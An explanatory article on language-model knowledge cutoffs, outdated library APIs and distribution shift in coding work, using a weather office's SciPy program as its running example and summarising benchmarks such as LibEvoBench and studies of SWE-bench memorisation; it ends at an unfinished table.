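# Knowledge cutoffs and changing software projects: the limits of a language model's advice and how to keep it current

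## What a trained model knows and what changes in a software project

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. People who write software with a model's help soon run into the cutoff, because the public code their program relies on has changed since that date and the model still recommends the old way of using it. A newer model reduces this problem, but it helps much less with judging whether advice is right for a particular project. That depends on what the project's owners want the software to do, most of which isn't in any public text and which they keep revising.

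### Weights and context

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program builds an answer by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. To train a model, a developer gathers an enormous body of text, the corpus, and runs the model over stretches of it. After each prediction, the developer adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Later rounds of training, on worked examples and graded answers, adjust the same weights. The developer then stops training and releases the model, and after that the weights stay the same no matter how many people use it or what they type.

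An answer can therefore draw on the model's weights, which hold what it remembers from training, and on its context, which is the text it receives while it works, such as the request, files, documentation and earlier messages. If a user corrects the model, the correction goes into the context and affects answers only while it stays there. A new conversation starts without the correction unless a program has saved it and adds it back.

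Developers publish their models' cutoffs. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and warns that the models may not know of later events. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for that newer model, which was released on September 1 and so was already at least two months behind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026. By early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 lacked roughly five months of software releases and GPT-6 Astra roughly seven. Both models have large contexts. GPT-6 Astra accepts 1,050,000 tokens, which is more than a small project's entire code, so the difficulty for a project of that size is getting the right text into the context.

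### A small project

Suppose a town's weather office has a short Python program that reads the previous day's hourly temperatures from a file every morning, counts how many fall into each five-degree band, and draws a chart.

The office's program gets its counting code from a library, a package of code that other people publish for reuse. A library's API is the set of functions, parameters and conventions through which programs use it. Here the program calls `scipy.histogram` from SciPy, a widely used library for scientific computing.

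Libraries are released in numbered versions, and a new version can contain a breaking change, which makes code written for an earlier version fail or behave differently. One such change removed this function. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the removal among the changes collected from SciPy 1.12.0 to 1.15.0; the recommended replacement is `numpy.histogram`. Once the office upgrades SciPy, its old line of code will stop with an error. Under semantic versioning, a common convention, a breaking change should raise the first number, but SciPy's stayed at 1 throughout these releases, so the version number gives little warning of the change.

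The office has not upgraded yet. Its dependency file, `requirements.txt`, lists the libraries the program needs, including the line `scipy==1.11.4`. This line is a version pin, which fixes the exact version so that the program runs against the same SciPy on every machine. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) examined about 70,000 such files from public projects and found that a large fraction of pinned libraries trailed well behind the latest release, some by several years. Upgrading takes work, so teams put it off. The office needs advice for SciPy 1.11.4, whatever the newest version is.

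The people responsible for the software also decide the office's requirements, meaning the things the software must do and the limits it must respect. For example, the chart must be ready by six in the morning. The staff have also agreed that when a sensor drops out for an hour, that hour is left out of the count.

The office maintains the program with a coding agent, a language model run inside software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and use tools. The model has the same weights as every other customer's copy. The agent adds a way to fetch more text into the model's context.

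### Three kinds of missing knowledge

The model can lack what the office needs for three reasons, and a newer model is a good remedy for only one of them.

Some public changes come after the cutoff. A model whose training text ends in December 2023 can't have learned about the later removal of `scipy.histogram`. Ashik and colleagues tested this situation with 270 changes from library versions released after December 2023, beyond the cutoff of most models then in wide use. The changes covered 45 functions that were deprecated or removed, 128 that were modified and 97 that were new. A model with a later cutoff, such as June 2026, could have learned from SciPy's 2024 release notes, but the gap can reopen with the next release.

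But the 2026 corpus contains those notes alongside many years of scripts, tutorials and forum answers that call `scipy.histogram`. Training raises the probability of whatever token came next in a text, whichever year someone wrote it. Cipollone and colleagues describe the result as many library versions compressed into a single set of weights, with no explicit mechanism to keep them apart. So the model may have learned about a change and still produce code for the wrong version. In the three libraries at the centre of their study (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, nine or ten versions of each), between 33% and 71% of the public API entries they tracked appeared, disappeared or changed parameters across those versions.

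A later cutoff helps here too, because more code for the recent versions exists by the time of training. It helps only partly, since even models whose cutoff fell after every version in the study did worse on the entries that had changed than on those that had not. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline toward newer releases to how much code for each version existed at training time, and if so, a recent release is at a disadvantage at any cutoff. The blending can also cause the opposite problem, where an office that stays on SciPy 1.11.4 receives code that needs a newer version. In the histogram case, `numpy.histogram` is a safe choice because it works with the old pin and after the upgrade, but many changes have no such option.

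The model lacks the office's decision about failed sensors for a different reason. Four people made it in a meeting, and no corpus contains it. Neither a cutoff of yesterday nor a bigger model would help. Publishing the program would help little, because its text would enter the next corpus as one weather program among many with different habits, and it would record what the office wanted on the day someone copied it.

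Decisions like this one often change during a project. *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) reports that between 20% and 53% of a project's original requirements change before it ends. That range comes from publications of 1995 and 1996, and projects now plan in shorter steps, so it is better read as a sign of scale than as a current rate. More recently, *Story points changes in agile iterative development* (Pasuksmit, Thongtanunam and Karunasekera, 2022) followed 19,349 work items in seven open-source projects after the team had assigned each item to a sprint, a short planned stretch of work. Items should be settled by then, but on average the team still revised the estimated effort of 10% of them. Depending on the project, 33% to 60% of those revised items also had their written information changed, compared with 9% to 17% of the rest. Many of the edits were clarifications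 that left the scope unchanged, but they still added information that the text had lacked.

Davis and colleagues name several causes of such changes, including two that make requirements hard to anticipate from training text. People try a prototype, or use the current version, and then want something else, so these requirements arise only once there is software to try. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of staged programming tasks in which 85 of the 147 groups of later requirements depended on information that was unavailable earlier in the task.

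### Two projects, one prompt

A model cannot work out an unstated requirement that the context leaves open, however capable it is. A short argument shows this and gives the best score that the model can reach by guessing.

In a hypothetical second town, weather office B has exactly the same program and version pins as the first office, A. B's staff made the opposite decision about failed sensors. The newspaper that prints their chart wants all 24 hours, so the program should fill a missing hour with the last reading before it. Neither office has written its decision down. Both now send the same files and the same request for a function that prepares yesterday's readings for the chart.

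1. The model's probabilities depend on its weights and its context, and on nothing else.
2. Both offices use the same model, so the weights are the same. They sent the same text, so the context is the same.
3. Every possible answer therefore has the same probability for A as for B. The two offices may still receive different functions, because picking tokens involves chance, but the chance has no connection with which office is asking.
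4. No function both leaves the missing hour out and fills it in. If *a* is the probability of an answer that suits A, and *b* the probability of one that suits B, then *a* + *b* is at most 1.

An answer certain to suit A is therefore certain to fail B. Among all the offices that would send exactly this context, let *p* be the share that want missing hours left out. The expected share of offices that get a suitable function is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Since *a* and *b* add up to at most 1, this is at most the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

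With *p* = 0.6, a model that always leaves the hour out is right for 60% of the offices, and one that always fills it in is right for 40%. A model that leaves the hour out six times in ten, in proportion to what offices want, is right for 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, or 52%. No model can do better than 60%, though better training can bring a model up to that level by teaching it which choice is more common. Getting everything right becomes less likely as a request leaves more decisions open. If it leaves five undecided, each with a 60% favorite and each independent of the others, a fixed answer gets all five right in at most 0.6⁵ of the projects, about 8%.

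The argument holds even though two projects rarely send identical text, because *p* is a share of all the projects, real or possible, that would send a given context. Each extra file narrows that group. If a comment in A's program reads "skip dead hours", the hour should be skipped in nearly every project with that comment, so *p* is close to 1 and the bound hardly matters. The bound also hardly matters where almost every project has the same requirement, such as the right date on the chart, even if nobody states it. The problem is limited to decisions on which reasonable projects differ and which the context doesn't settle, and the number of those varies a great deal between requests.

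Writing one function with a setting that lets it serve both offices doesn't remove the guess, because the model still has to choose a default. If the model instead points out the setting and leaves the choice to the user, it is in effect asking which office the code is for.

The two projects can also be one project on two dates. On Monday, office A wants missing hours left out. On Wednesday, the newspaper calls and the staff change their minds. If someone sends Monday's request again on Thursday with the same files, the model's answer can reflect that change only by luck.

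### Asking, looking and being told

Every way out makes the two contexts differ. (Training a separate copy of the model on each office's documents would make the weights differ instead, which is a costlier way of supplying the same information.)

The model can ask the user about failed sensors. A truthful answer takes a few seconds and removes the 60% ceiling on that point. But the model has to treat the matter as open, and one with a strong habit of leaving gaps out may write the function without asking. The user also has to know the answer. Sometimes nobody has decided yet, and the question is then useful because it shows that a decision is needed.

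A coding agent can also look in the project. If office A has a test that feeds in a day with one dead hour and checks that the chart counts 23 readings, the agent can learn the rule from that test without asking anyone. It can also find public information that the model lacks. The dependency file gives the SciPy version, and a one-line command shows whether the installed copy still has `scipy.histogram`. But the agent can't find a decision that exists only in four people's heads, and older code is evidence of what the office used to want.

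Someone can also tell the model, either in the request itself or in a file of instructions that the agent loads each time. A single sentence about missing hours is enough to distinguish A from B, and if it is in the file, it applies to every later request too. Somebody then has to keep the file current. If the office changes its mind on Wednesday and nobody edits the sentence, the model's context on Thursday will still contain Monday's rule, and a model that follows its instructions will produce the wrong chart.

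## Finding out where the model's knowledge ends and which library versions it knows

Before the weather office relies on a model for its SciPy upgrade, it should find out when the model's knowledge ends and how well the model knows the two releases involved. The model's documentation usually gives the cutoff date. The office needs to test how well the model knows each release, because a model can give parameters from an older release even when its cutoff is long after the newer one came out.

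### Published dates and the age of a model's knowledge

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for all four of its current models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. In September, the cutoffs Anthropic listed ranged from February 2025 for Haiku 4.5 to June 2026 for Fable 5.1, with January 2026 for Sonnet 5 and May 2026 for Opus 5. A team that used Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model, for routine work got knowledge sixteen months older than Fable 5.1's.

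A published cutoff date can have more than one meaning. The comparison table gives February 2025 for Haiku 4.5, but an Anthropic help page gives July 2025. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), an independent survey of developers' documentation, attributes the difference to Anthropic's practice of publishing two dates. The reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, while the training data cutoff covers a broader range of dates. Other developers usually publish one date. Where there are two, the earlier one is safer for planning library work.

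A model's knowledge is already some months old at release, because the developer needs time to finish training and testing. It gets older while people use the model:

age in use = (release date − cutoff) + (today − release date)

The age is today's date minus the cutoff, because the release date cancels out. Keeping the two parts separate is still useful, because the first never changes after release and the second grows until the user switches models. The table gives both parts for December 5, 2026, in rounded months. A date that has only a month is counted from the last day of that month. The release date for Claude Fable 5 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, and the release date for GPT-6 Astra comes from LLM Reference, a catalogue of models. The Gemini dates come from Google's *Gemini models*, which lists the model's latest update as November 2025.

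| Model | Published cutoff | Release | Cutoff to release | Since release | Age in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 | 12 | 22 |

Anthropic now lists Claude Fable 5 as a legacy model but will keep it available until at least June 9, 2027. A project still using it then will rely on knowledge more than sixteen months old.

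A newer model doesn't always have a later cutoff. Fable 5.2 has the same June 2026 cutoff as Fable 5.1. But the survey of cutoff dates lists a cutoff of September 2024 for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, released a month later, a gain of eleven months. A model's release date is a poor guide to its cutoff, so it is worth looking up both.

### Asking the model, and measuring the cutoff

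A model asked for its knowledge cutoff often gives a date that is too early. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds of date for 35 models released up to August 2025: the developer's published cutoff, the cutoff the model gave when asked, and one that the researchers measured. Of the 23 models with both a published and a self-reported cutoff, 17 gave a date earlier than the published one and six gave the same date.

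A more recent example is *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Its writer asked GPT-5.5 for its cutoff and got June 2024, although the published cutoff was December 2025. The writer suspected that OpenAI was quietly serving a different model. The post is only an anecdote, but a wrong self-report would be enough to explain the mismatch.

A model can misstate its cutoff because it has no record of its own training to consult, so it gives whatever date its weights and context make probable. The training data can make a wrong date probable. It contains relatively little about its final months, because people go on writing about any given month for years, and it contains many statements about the cutoffs of earlier models. Some developers put the correct date in the instructions that their service adds before a conversation, as Alibaba does for its recent Qwen models.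 The model can then repeat that date, which works as long as the instructions are right.

To measure a cutoff, Pęzik and colleagues asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. They kept only questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500. A statistical procedure then divided the dated scores into stretches with different averages, with a penalty for each extra division so that a few low scores by chance wouldn't look like a cutoff.

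| Model | Published cutoff | Self-reported | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

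For GPT-4o, Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the published cutoff was close to a measured drop in score. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the drop came ten months before the published cutoff. After its drop, GPT-OSS-120B declined to answer only 32% of the questions, compared with 77% for Grok-4 and 95% for Claude Sonnet 4, although its average score had fallen to 0.19 out of 2. Its users would therefore get many more wrong answers than users of the other two models.

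Several models also have an earlier drop, but the last drop is better evidence of a cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. In at least eleven models from nine developers, the first drop falls on February 19 or 26, 2023. That timing seems more likely to reflect a change in the questions, or in the public web text that all of the companies collect, than nine companies ending a training phase within a week of each other. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a drop like the first may mark the end of an initial training phase, after which developers added a more limited supply of later text, and that may be right for some models.

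News is also only one kind of text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced the effective cutoff, the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular resource appears to end. The paper estimated this date by testing which of a resource's successive versions a model predicted most easily. Effective cutoffs often differed drastically from the reported ones, and they differed between resources in the same model.

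Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in open training datasets. Pęzik and colleagues summarize the result: a fresh crawl of the web brings in a lot of outdated content, and deduplication misses many old copies. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so it works only on open models. The general point applies to software too, since every library is a separate resource with its own history. A model may not know SciPy 1.15 even if that version came out before the model's cutoff.

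### Testing knowledge of particular versions

LibEvoBench, which Cipollone and colleagues published in June 2026, tests this directly for PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. For each library, they chose the ten versions that public projects pinned most often. They then excluded SciPy 1.5 because it was too old for their tools, which left 29 versions.

To establish the right answers, they installed each version, listed what it contained and compared the list with the library's official documentation index. They counted an entry as present only when the two agreed, and about 3.4% of cases remained ambiguous. They called an entry stable if its signature (its name and list of parameters) was the same in every version covered, and evolving if a release had added, removed or changed it.

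The benchmark has about 124,000 items, in three tasks:

- **API calling.** Cipollone and colleagues took code from a public project that pins the library, deleted a call to the library, and had the model fill the gap.
- **API identification.** The model received part of a function's path and a description without the name, and had to supply the name. One item describes the inverse fast Hankel transform under `scipy.fft`, and the answer is `ifht`.
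- **Signature recall.** From the full name of a function and a library version, the model had to write out the entire signature from memory.

The prompts for API calling had four levels, to test which information helped. L0 contains only the surrounding code. L1 adds a redacted description of the missing function, and L2 also adds the exact library version. L3 keeps the version but replaces the description with the function's name, so the model only has to get the parameters right.

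LibEvoBench scores function names by the share of answers that match exactly. L3 measures recall, the share of the expected parameters that the model includes. Signature recall uses F1, which also lowers the score for parameters that don't belong. Unlike GitChameleon 2.0, a smaller benchmark that runs the code, LibEvoBench compares text. Its absolute scores are therefore somewhat harsh, because in the API calling task a different function counts as wrong even if it would have worked.

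A program can also use the record of versions to sort wrong answers. An *invalid* answer is a function that exists in the target version but is the wrong one. An *anachronistic* answer is missing from the target version but exists in another, such as `scipy.histogram` for a SciPy release that no longer has it. An *unknown* answer appears in none of the recorded versions and is most likely made up. The last two labels also apply to parameters.

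Cipollone and colleagues combine the results in a Software Evolution Understanding Score, or SEUS. For each version, let *S* be the score on stable entries and *E* the score on evolving ones. Their harmonic mean is *B* = 2*SE*/(*S* + *E*), which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't make up for poor results on changed functions by doing well on stable ones. For one library and one task, the score is then

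(average of *B* over versions) − 0.5 × (standard deviation of *E* over versions) − 0.5 × *A*

where *A* is the percentage of anachronistic errors on evolving entries. SEUS is the average of this figure over all pairs of library and task.

Suppose a library has two versions and a model scores 90 on stable entries in both. On evolving entries it scores 90 for the older version and 60 for the newer, and 5% of its answers on those entries are anachronistic. *B* is 90 for the older version and 2 × 90 × 60 / 150 = 72 for the newer, an average of 81. Subtracting half the standard deviation of 90 and 60 (7.5 points) and half the anachronism rate (2.5 points) gives a final score of 71, compared with a plain average of 82.5 for the four results. The weights of 0.5 are arbitrary, but Cipollone and colleagues tried 25 combinations and the ranking of models barely changed.

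### How the models did

They tested thirteen models, with no tools and, in the main runs, no reasoning before the answer. These are the results for the best models:

| Model | Stable | Evolving | Difference | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
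| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

All of them did worse on evolving entries, and the gap was largest for the most recent library versions. The gap also varied widely by task. When GPT-5.5 had to write out SciPy signatures, it scored 99.0 on stable functions and 80.1 on evolving ones. But in NumPy API calling, several of the older or smaller models did slightly better on evolving entries, possibly because real code uses those functions a lot.

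Newer versions of these models have since come out, so the scores are probably out of date. The gap between stable and evolving entries fell from 12.2 points for GPT-5.1 to 5.6 for GPT-5.4 in a few months, but GPT-5.5 did not narrow it further. A current model may well do better than any in the table, but the gap may remain.

Naming the version, which is the only difference between L1 and L2, barely changed accuracy in any model family. Most functions in the calling task are stable, so the version makes no difference to them and the average could hide an effect on the others. But even for evolving PyTorch functions alone, naming the version changed accuracy by only 1.2 points for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.1 for Sonnet 4.6.

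Stating the version also had few errors to correct, because even for evolving functions, only around 1% of most models' answers named a function from the wrong version. When the models failed, they usually chose another real function or invented one. This result applies only to the choice of function, because every prompt that tested parameters already included the version. A line like "use SciPy 1.11.4" shouldn't give anyone much confidence that the code fits that version, but it is still sensible to include one, since a coding agent can use it to find the right documentation.

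Adding the redacted description, by contrast, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues present this as a benefit of documentation, which is only partly right. They cut each description down to its opening prose, at most 600 characters, and removed the function's name and any mention of versions. This also left out the parameter list, which someone upgrading a library most needs to see. The description mainly identifies the function the programmer had in mind, which is often unclear from the surrounding code, so much of the gain may come from a clearer question. The gain doesn't measure how far the full documentation would fix outdated knowledge, and that effect could be larger or smaller.

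More reasoning raised scores but left the pattern in place. Cipollone and colleagues repeated the PyTorch tests with reasoning on for three models and compared the gap between stable and evolving entries in the oldest and newest releases:

| Model | Gap without reasoning, oldest to newest | Gap with reasoning, oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 to 24.8 | 5.2 to 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 to 20.2 | 5.5 to 17.8 |
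| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 to 11.5 | 4.7 to 10.9 |

The gap grew by about 17 points for GPT-5.1, 12 or 13 for Gemini 3 Flash and 6 for Sonnet 4.6, with or without reasoning. A model can work out by reasoning which function makes sense, but it can't deduce that a maintainer renamed a parameter last spring. It would have to look that up, and when Cipollone and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool, the model never used it.

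### Why recent changes are harder

Cipollone and colleagues measured how long before or after each model's cutoff every library version came out, and grouped the versions into ten-month periods. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs fall after all 29 versions, the gap still grew toward the newest releases, while scores on stable entries stayed flat. The growth in these three models therefore can't be explained by versions coming out after the cutoff.

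Some other models, with cutoffs in the middle of the range, lost 4.8 points on evolving entries across the periods before the cutoff and a further 8.3 points after it. The cutoff matters, but more than a third of the decline came before it.

Cipollone and colleagues attribute the drop in scores near the cutoff to how little code was available at training time. A version released a month before the cutoff has hardly any users, tutorials or forum answers, while one released a year before has had time to collect them. They argue that closeness to the cutoff can't itself be the cause, because the stable and evolving entries come from the same releases and only the evolving scores fall.

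That comparison is good evidence against some alternatives. For example, if newer projects simply had more complicated code, scores on the stable functions should have fallen too. It is weaker evidence about closeness to the cutoff. A model can learn a stable function from code of any year, so a lack of recent text would hurt only its scores on functions that had changed, which is the observed pattern. The results therefore fit the idea that scarce text lowers scores, but they can't separate the effect of a version's popularity from that of its newness, because a new version has had less time to become popular. A better test would compare two versions of about the same age, one that most projects adopted and one that most skipped. The counts of pinned versions that Cipollone and colleagues collected could be a starting point.

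The mix of functions may also affect the scores. The evolving group includes newly added functions in the newest releases and some functions in the oldest releases that maintainers later withdrew. If new functions tend to be more specialized or have longer parameter lists, scores would fall toward recent releases even if there were equal amounts of text for each release. Tracking the same functions across a change would help show whether the mix affects the scores.

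Limited model capacity seems less likely to explain the decline. The three sizes of Qwen3.5, from 35 billion to 397 billion parameters, were presumably trained on the same corpus. The larger models scored higher throughout, but all three models' scores fell by similar amounts from version to version.

The wrong answers give a rough idea of how much the models confuse one version with another. When GPT-5.5 wrote out the signatures of changed PyTorch functions, 6.3% of its parameters belonged to a different version and 6.5% matched no recorded version. For SciPy, the figures were 4.5% and 16.2%. Confusion between versions accounts for about half of the wrong parameters in PyTorch but only about a fifth in SciPy. The rest look more like guesses, as one would expect where the model had seen little code. Some of these may be valid, because a function can accept parameters that its signature doesn't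 list.

Scarcity of text is the best-supported explanation, though the evidence is indirect. Cipollone and colleagues also found the decline in Django, Transformers and aiohttp, so it isn't limited to scientific computing. For a team planning an upgrade, the decline means that a model has probably learned the last releases before its cutoff least well.

### A test for a project's own dependencies

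LibEvoBench covers only three libraries, and a project may depend on none of them. But a team can apply the benchmark's method to its own libraries and get a useful answer in an afternoon.

An older study, *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), gives a good template for the questions. It collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. It then took 28,125 functions from public code, cut each one off just before it called a function from one of the pairs, and had seven models complete it. All seven, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 7B, had trouble with deprecated calls. The models' results also differed significantly depending on whether the code before the cut came from an outdated function or an up-to-date one. Those models are long out of date, but one of the study's examples is still useful. PyTorch's function for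 least-squares fitting was once `torch.gels`. Version 1.2, in August 2019, deprecated it in favor of `torch.lstsq`, and version 1.9, in June 2021, deprecated that in favor of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. "Which function should I use for least squares?" therefore has three correct answers, depending on the version.

A test built on such changes could go like this:

1. From the release notes of the libraries that matter most to the project, pick 40 functions that changed between the pinned version and the version the project expects to move to. Include renamed functions as well as changed parameters. Leave out anything newer than the model's cutoff and assume that the model doesn't know it. Add 20 functions that stayed the same.
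2. Ask about each changed function twice, once for each version. Name the function, the library and the exact version, and ask for the signature alone. If a release renamed or replaced the function, describe the task and ask which function to use. Ask about the unchanged functions once. This makes 100 questions, which a short script can send.
3. Start a new conversation for every question, and switch off web search, tools and access to the project's files. Otherwise the test will measure what the model can find, and old code in the context may push it toward old functions.
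4. Take the correct answers from the libraries themselves. Install each version in its own environment and print the signatures with Python's `inspect.signature`. For the few functions where that fails, use the documentation for that exact version. Ignore type annotations, but require every parameter name.

The measure to use is how many of the 40 changed functions the model got right for *both* versions. The overall percentage of correct answers is misleading, because a model that ignores the version and gives the same answer for both versions of a function could score 50%.

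If the model got only the older version of a function right, its knowledge of that function is out of date, and the team should give it the newer documentation before starting the upgrade. If it got only the newer version right, the risk is to projects that don't upgrade. The weather office, for example, would receive code that doesn't run on SciPy 1.11.4. If it got both versions wrong, the team should assume the model doesn't know the function. The 20 unchanged functions are a check on the test itself. If the model misses more than two or three of them, it either doesn't know the library well or has misunderstood the questions.

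Forty functions are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to rank good models. If a model gets 36 of 40 right for both versions, its rate over all similar functions could plausibly be from 77% to 96%, so another model that gets 33 may be just as good. Detecting a difference of about six points, like those between stable and evolving entries for the best models in LibEvoBench, would take hundreds of questions. If the 40 functions include ten from each of four libraries, the result for any one library can show only a gross failure, such as two right out of ten.

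The test is also stricter than ordinary programming. In LibEvoBench, when models had to write out whole signatures for changed functions, between 3.7% and 13.9% of the parameters they gave came from the wrong version. When they completed real code, at most 2.6% did. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that models writing code include only the parameters they are most confident in. Most of a model's code may therefore still work despite a poor score, but someone should give the model the documentation for the functions it got wrong, or check those calls before using them. The team can reuse the questions for the next model and will need new ones when it moves to another version of the library.

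## Judging advice on code unlike the training data

A team can easily check a model's knowledge of public functions by looking up the right answers. Most of a project's own code has no public documentation, so advice about it is harder to judge. Researchers call a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it is used on distribution shift. A software project can differ from the training data in its inputs or in its right answers.

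### Unfamiliar inputs and changed answers

Let *x* be the model's input, such as a request and some files, and let *y* be the correct code. P describes how often values of *x* and *y* occur in the training data, and Q describes how often they occur in the project.

In covariate shift, the inputs are unfamiliar, but the right answer to any given input is the same as it always was:

Q(*x*) ≠ P(*x*), while Q(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*)

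Suppose the weather office reads its sensors through a small library that the manufacturer gives to a few dozen customers. The library has recorded a missing hour as −999 since its first release. The model's training data may contain no code that uses the library. Private codebases and rarely used programming languages cause the same problem.

In concept shift, the inputs look familiar, but the right answer has changed:

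Q(*x*) ≈ P(*x*), while Q(*y* | *x*) ≠ P(*y* | *x*)

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o mini for a function using version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a plotting library. The function had to draw a violin plot, a chart of a distribution's shape, with the smoothing bandwidth scaled to 1.5. The model wrote `bw=1.5`, but that version had deprecated `bw` in favor of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The benchmark's test caught the mistake. A deprecated parameter usually keeps working for a while, so without that test the user might have got a chart without noticing the mistake. Strictly speaking, the version number makes this request a new input, but the request otherwise resembles years of seaborn code. The office's change of mind about failed sensors is a purer case, because Monday's request and Thursday's are identical.

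A user can sometimes spot covariate shift before the model answers, by searching public code for the sensor library's name and finding almost nothing. In concept shift the inputs look normal, so checking them alone can't reveal it. The model's probabilities don't help either, since years of consistent examples make the outdated answer very probable. The user has to compare the answer with a current source, such as the installed library or a test.

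A project can have both problems at once. If the office's private code has a `histogram` function that silently drops dead hours, the surrounding code is unfamiliar, but a call to `histogram` looks like one from any other program.

### Why the common answer wins

Suppose that 980 of 1,000 comparable examples in the training data use an old parameter and 20 use the new one, and that the model's probabilities roughly follow these counts. Bayes' rule, which a model only approximates, gives

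odds after reading the context = odds from training × strength of the evidence in the context

The odds for the new parameter start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. If a version number in the request makes the new parameter ten times more likely relative to the old one, the odds become 10 to 49, and the model writes the new parameter about 17% of the time. Reading the function's definition in the installed library gives the agent far stronger evidence, and a factor of 1,000 would raise the figure to about 95%. These factors are invented, but they show how a version number can affect a model's output and the model can still usually give the old answer.

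When the training data has hardly any examples of a library, the model's probabilities come mostly from similar-looking code. Most public Python code that handles missing readings uses pandas, which marks them with a not-a-number value. A model may therefore write code for the office that drops not-a-number values. That code runs without error but counts every −999 that marks a missing reading as an extremely cold hour. Borrowed code often runs because it was correct in the programs it came from.

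Familiarity also seems to help a model reason about text in its context. *MemoReason* (2026) gave models the same reasoning tasks about documents twice, once with real entities and once with fictitious ones. Scores dropped significantly with the fictitious entities, although direct recall of facts was not the main reason. The tasks weren't about code, but the results suggest that an unfamiliar project is harder for a model than a familiar one, even with all the relevant files in the context.

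### Remembered answers on public benchmarks

Developers often cite SWE-bench Verified as evidence that a model can handle real projects. Its 500 tasks come from twelve open-source Python repositories. In each task, an agent receives a real bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and it succeeds if its change passes hidden tests. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports top scores of 4.4% in the early days, 79.2% in December 2025 and 97% in September 2026.

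Some of that success comes from memory, which developers can't expect to help in the same way on a private project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. One task's hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, a web framework.

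Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested recall more systematically. They gave ten models only a bug report and the repository's name, and asked which file needed changing. The results for OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten, leave out reports that mentioned a file path or an import:

| Source of the bug reports | Correct file named by o3 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% |
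| Mostly newer reports from the same repositories | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects, including SciPy and NumPy | 47% |
| C# projects | 18% |

The drop from 70% to 50% is the best evidence that o3 remembered particular tasks, because the repositories are the same in both rows. The 47% for other popular projects is still high for a model that couldn't see any code. Some of it is probably informed guessing, since file names tend to describe their contents, but some must be knowledge of those projects. That knowledge is real, and useful to someone who works on SciPy. C# is widely used, so rarity alone can't explain the 18%. There is less evidence on really rare languages. In Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, models generally did better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript, which are also very common. A language's popularity is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do.

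### The same bugs with different names

A model may score lower on an unfamiliar project only because the project's tasks are harder. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, dealt with this by keeping the tasks and disguising the repositories. They reworded the bug report and renamed the project's files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. In the code around the bug, they also reordered definitions and rewrote passages without changing what the code did. They ran the tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code still worked and still had the bug.

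| Model | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
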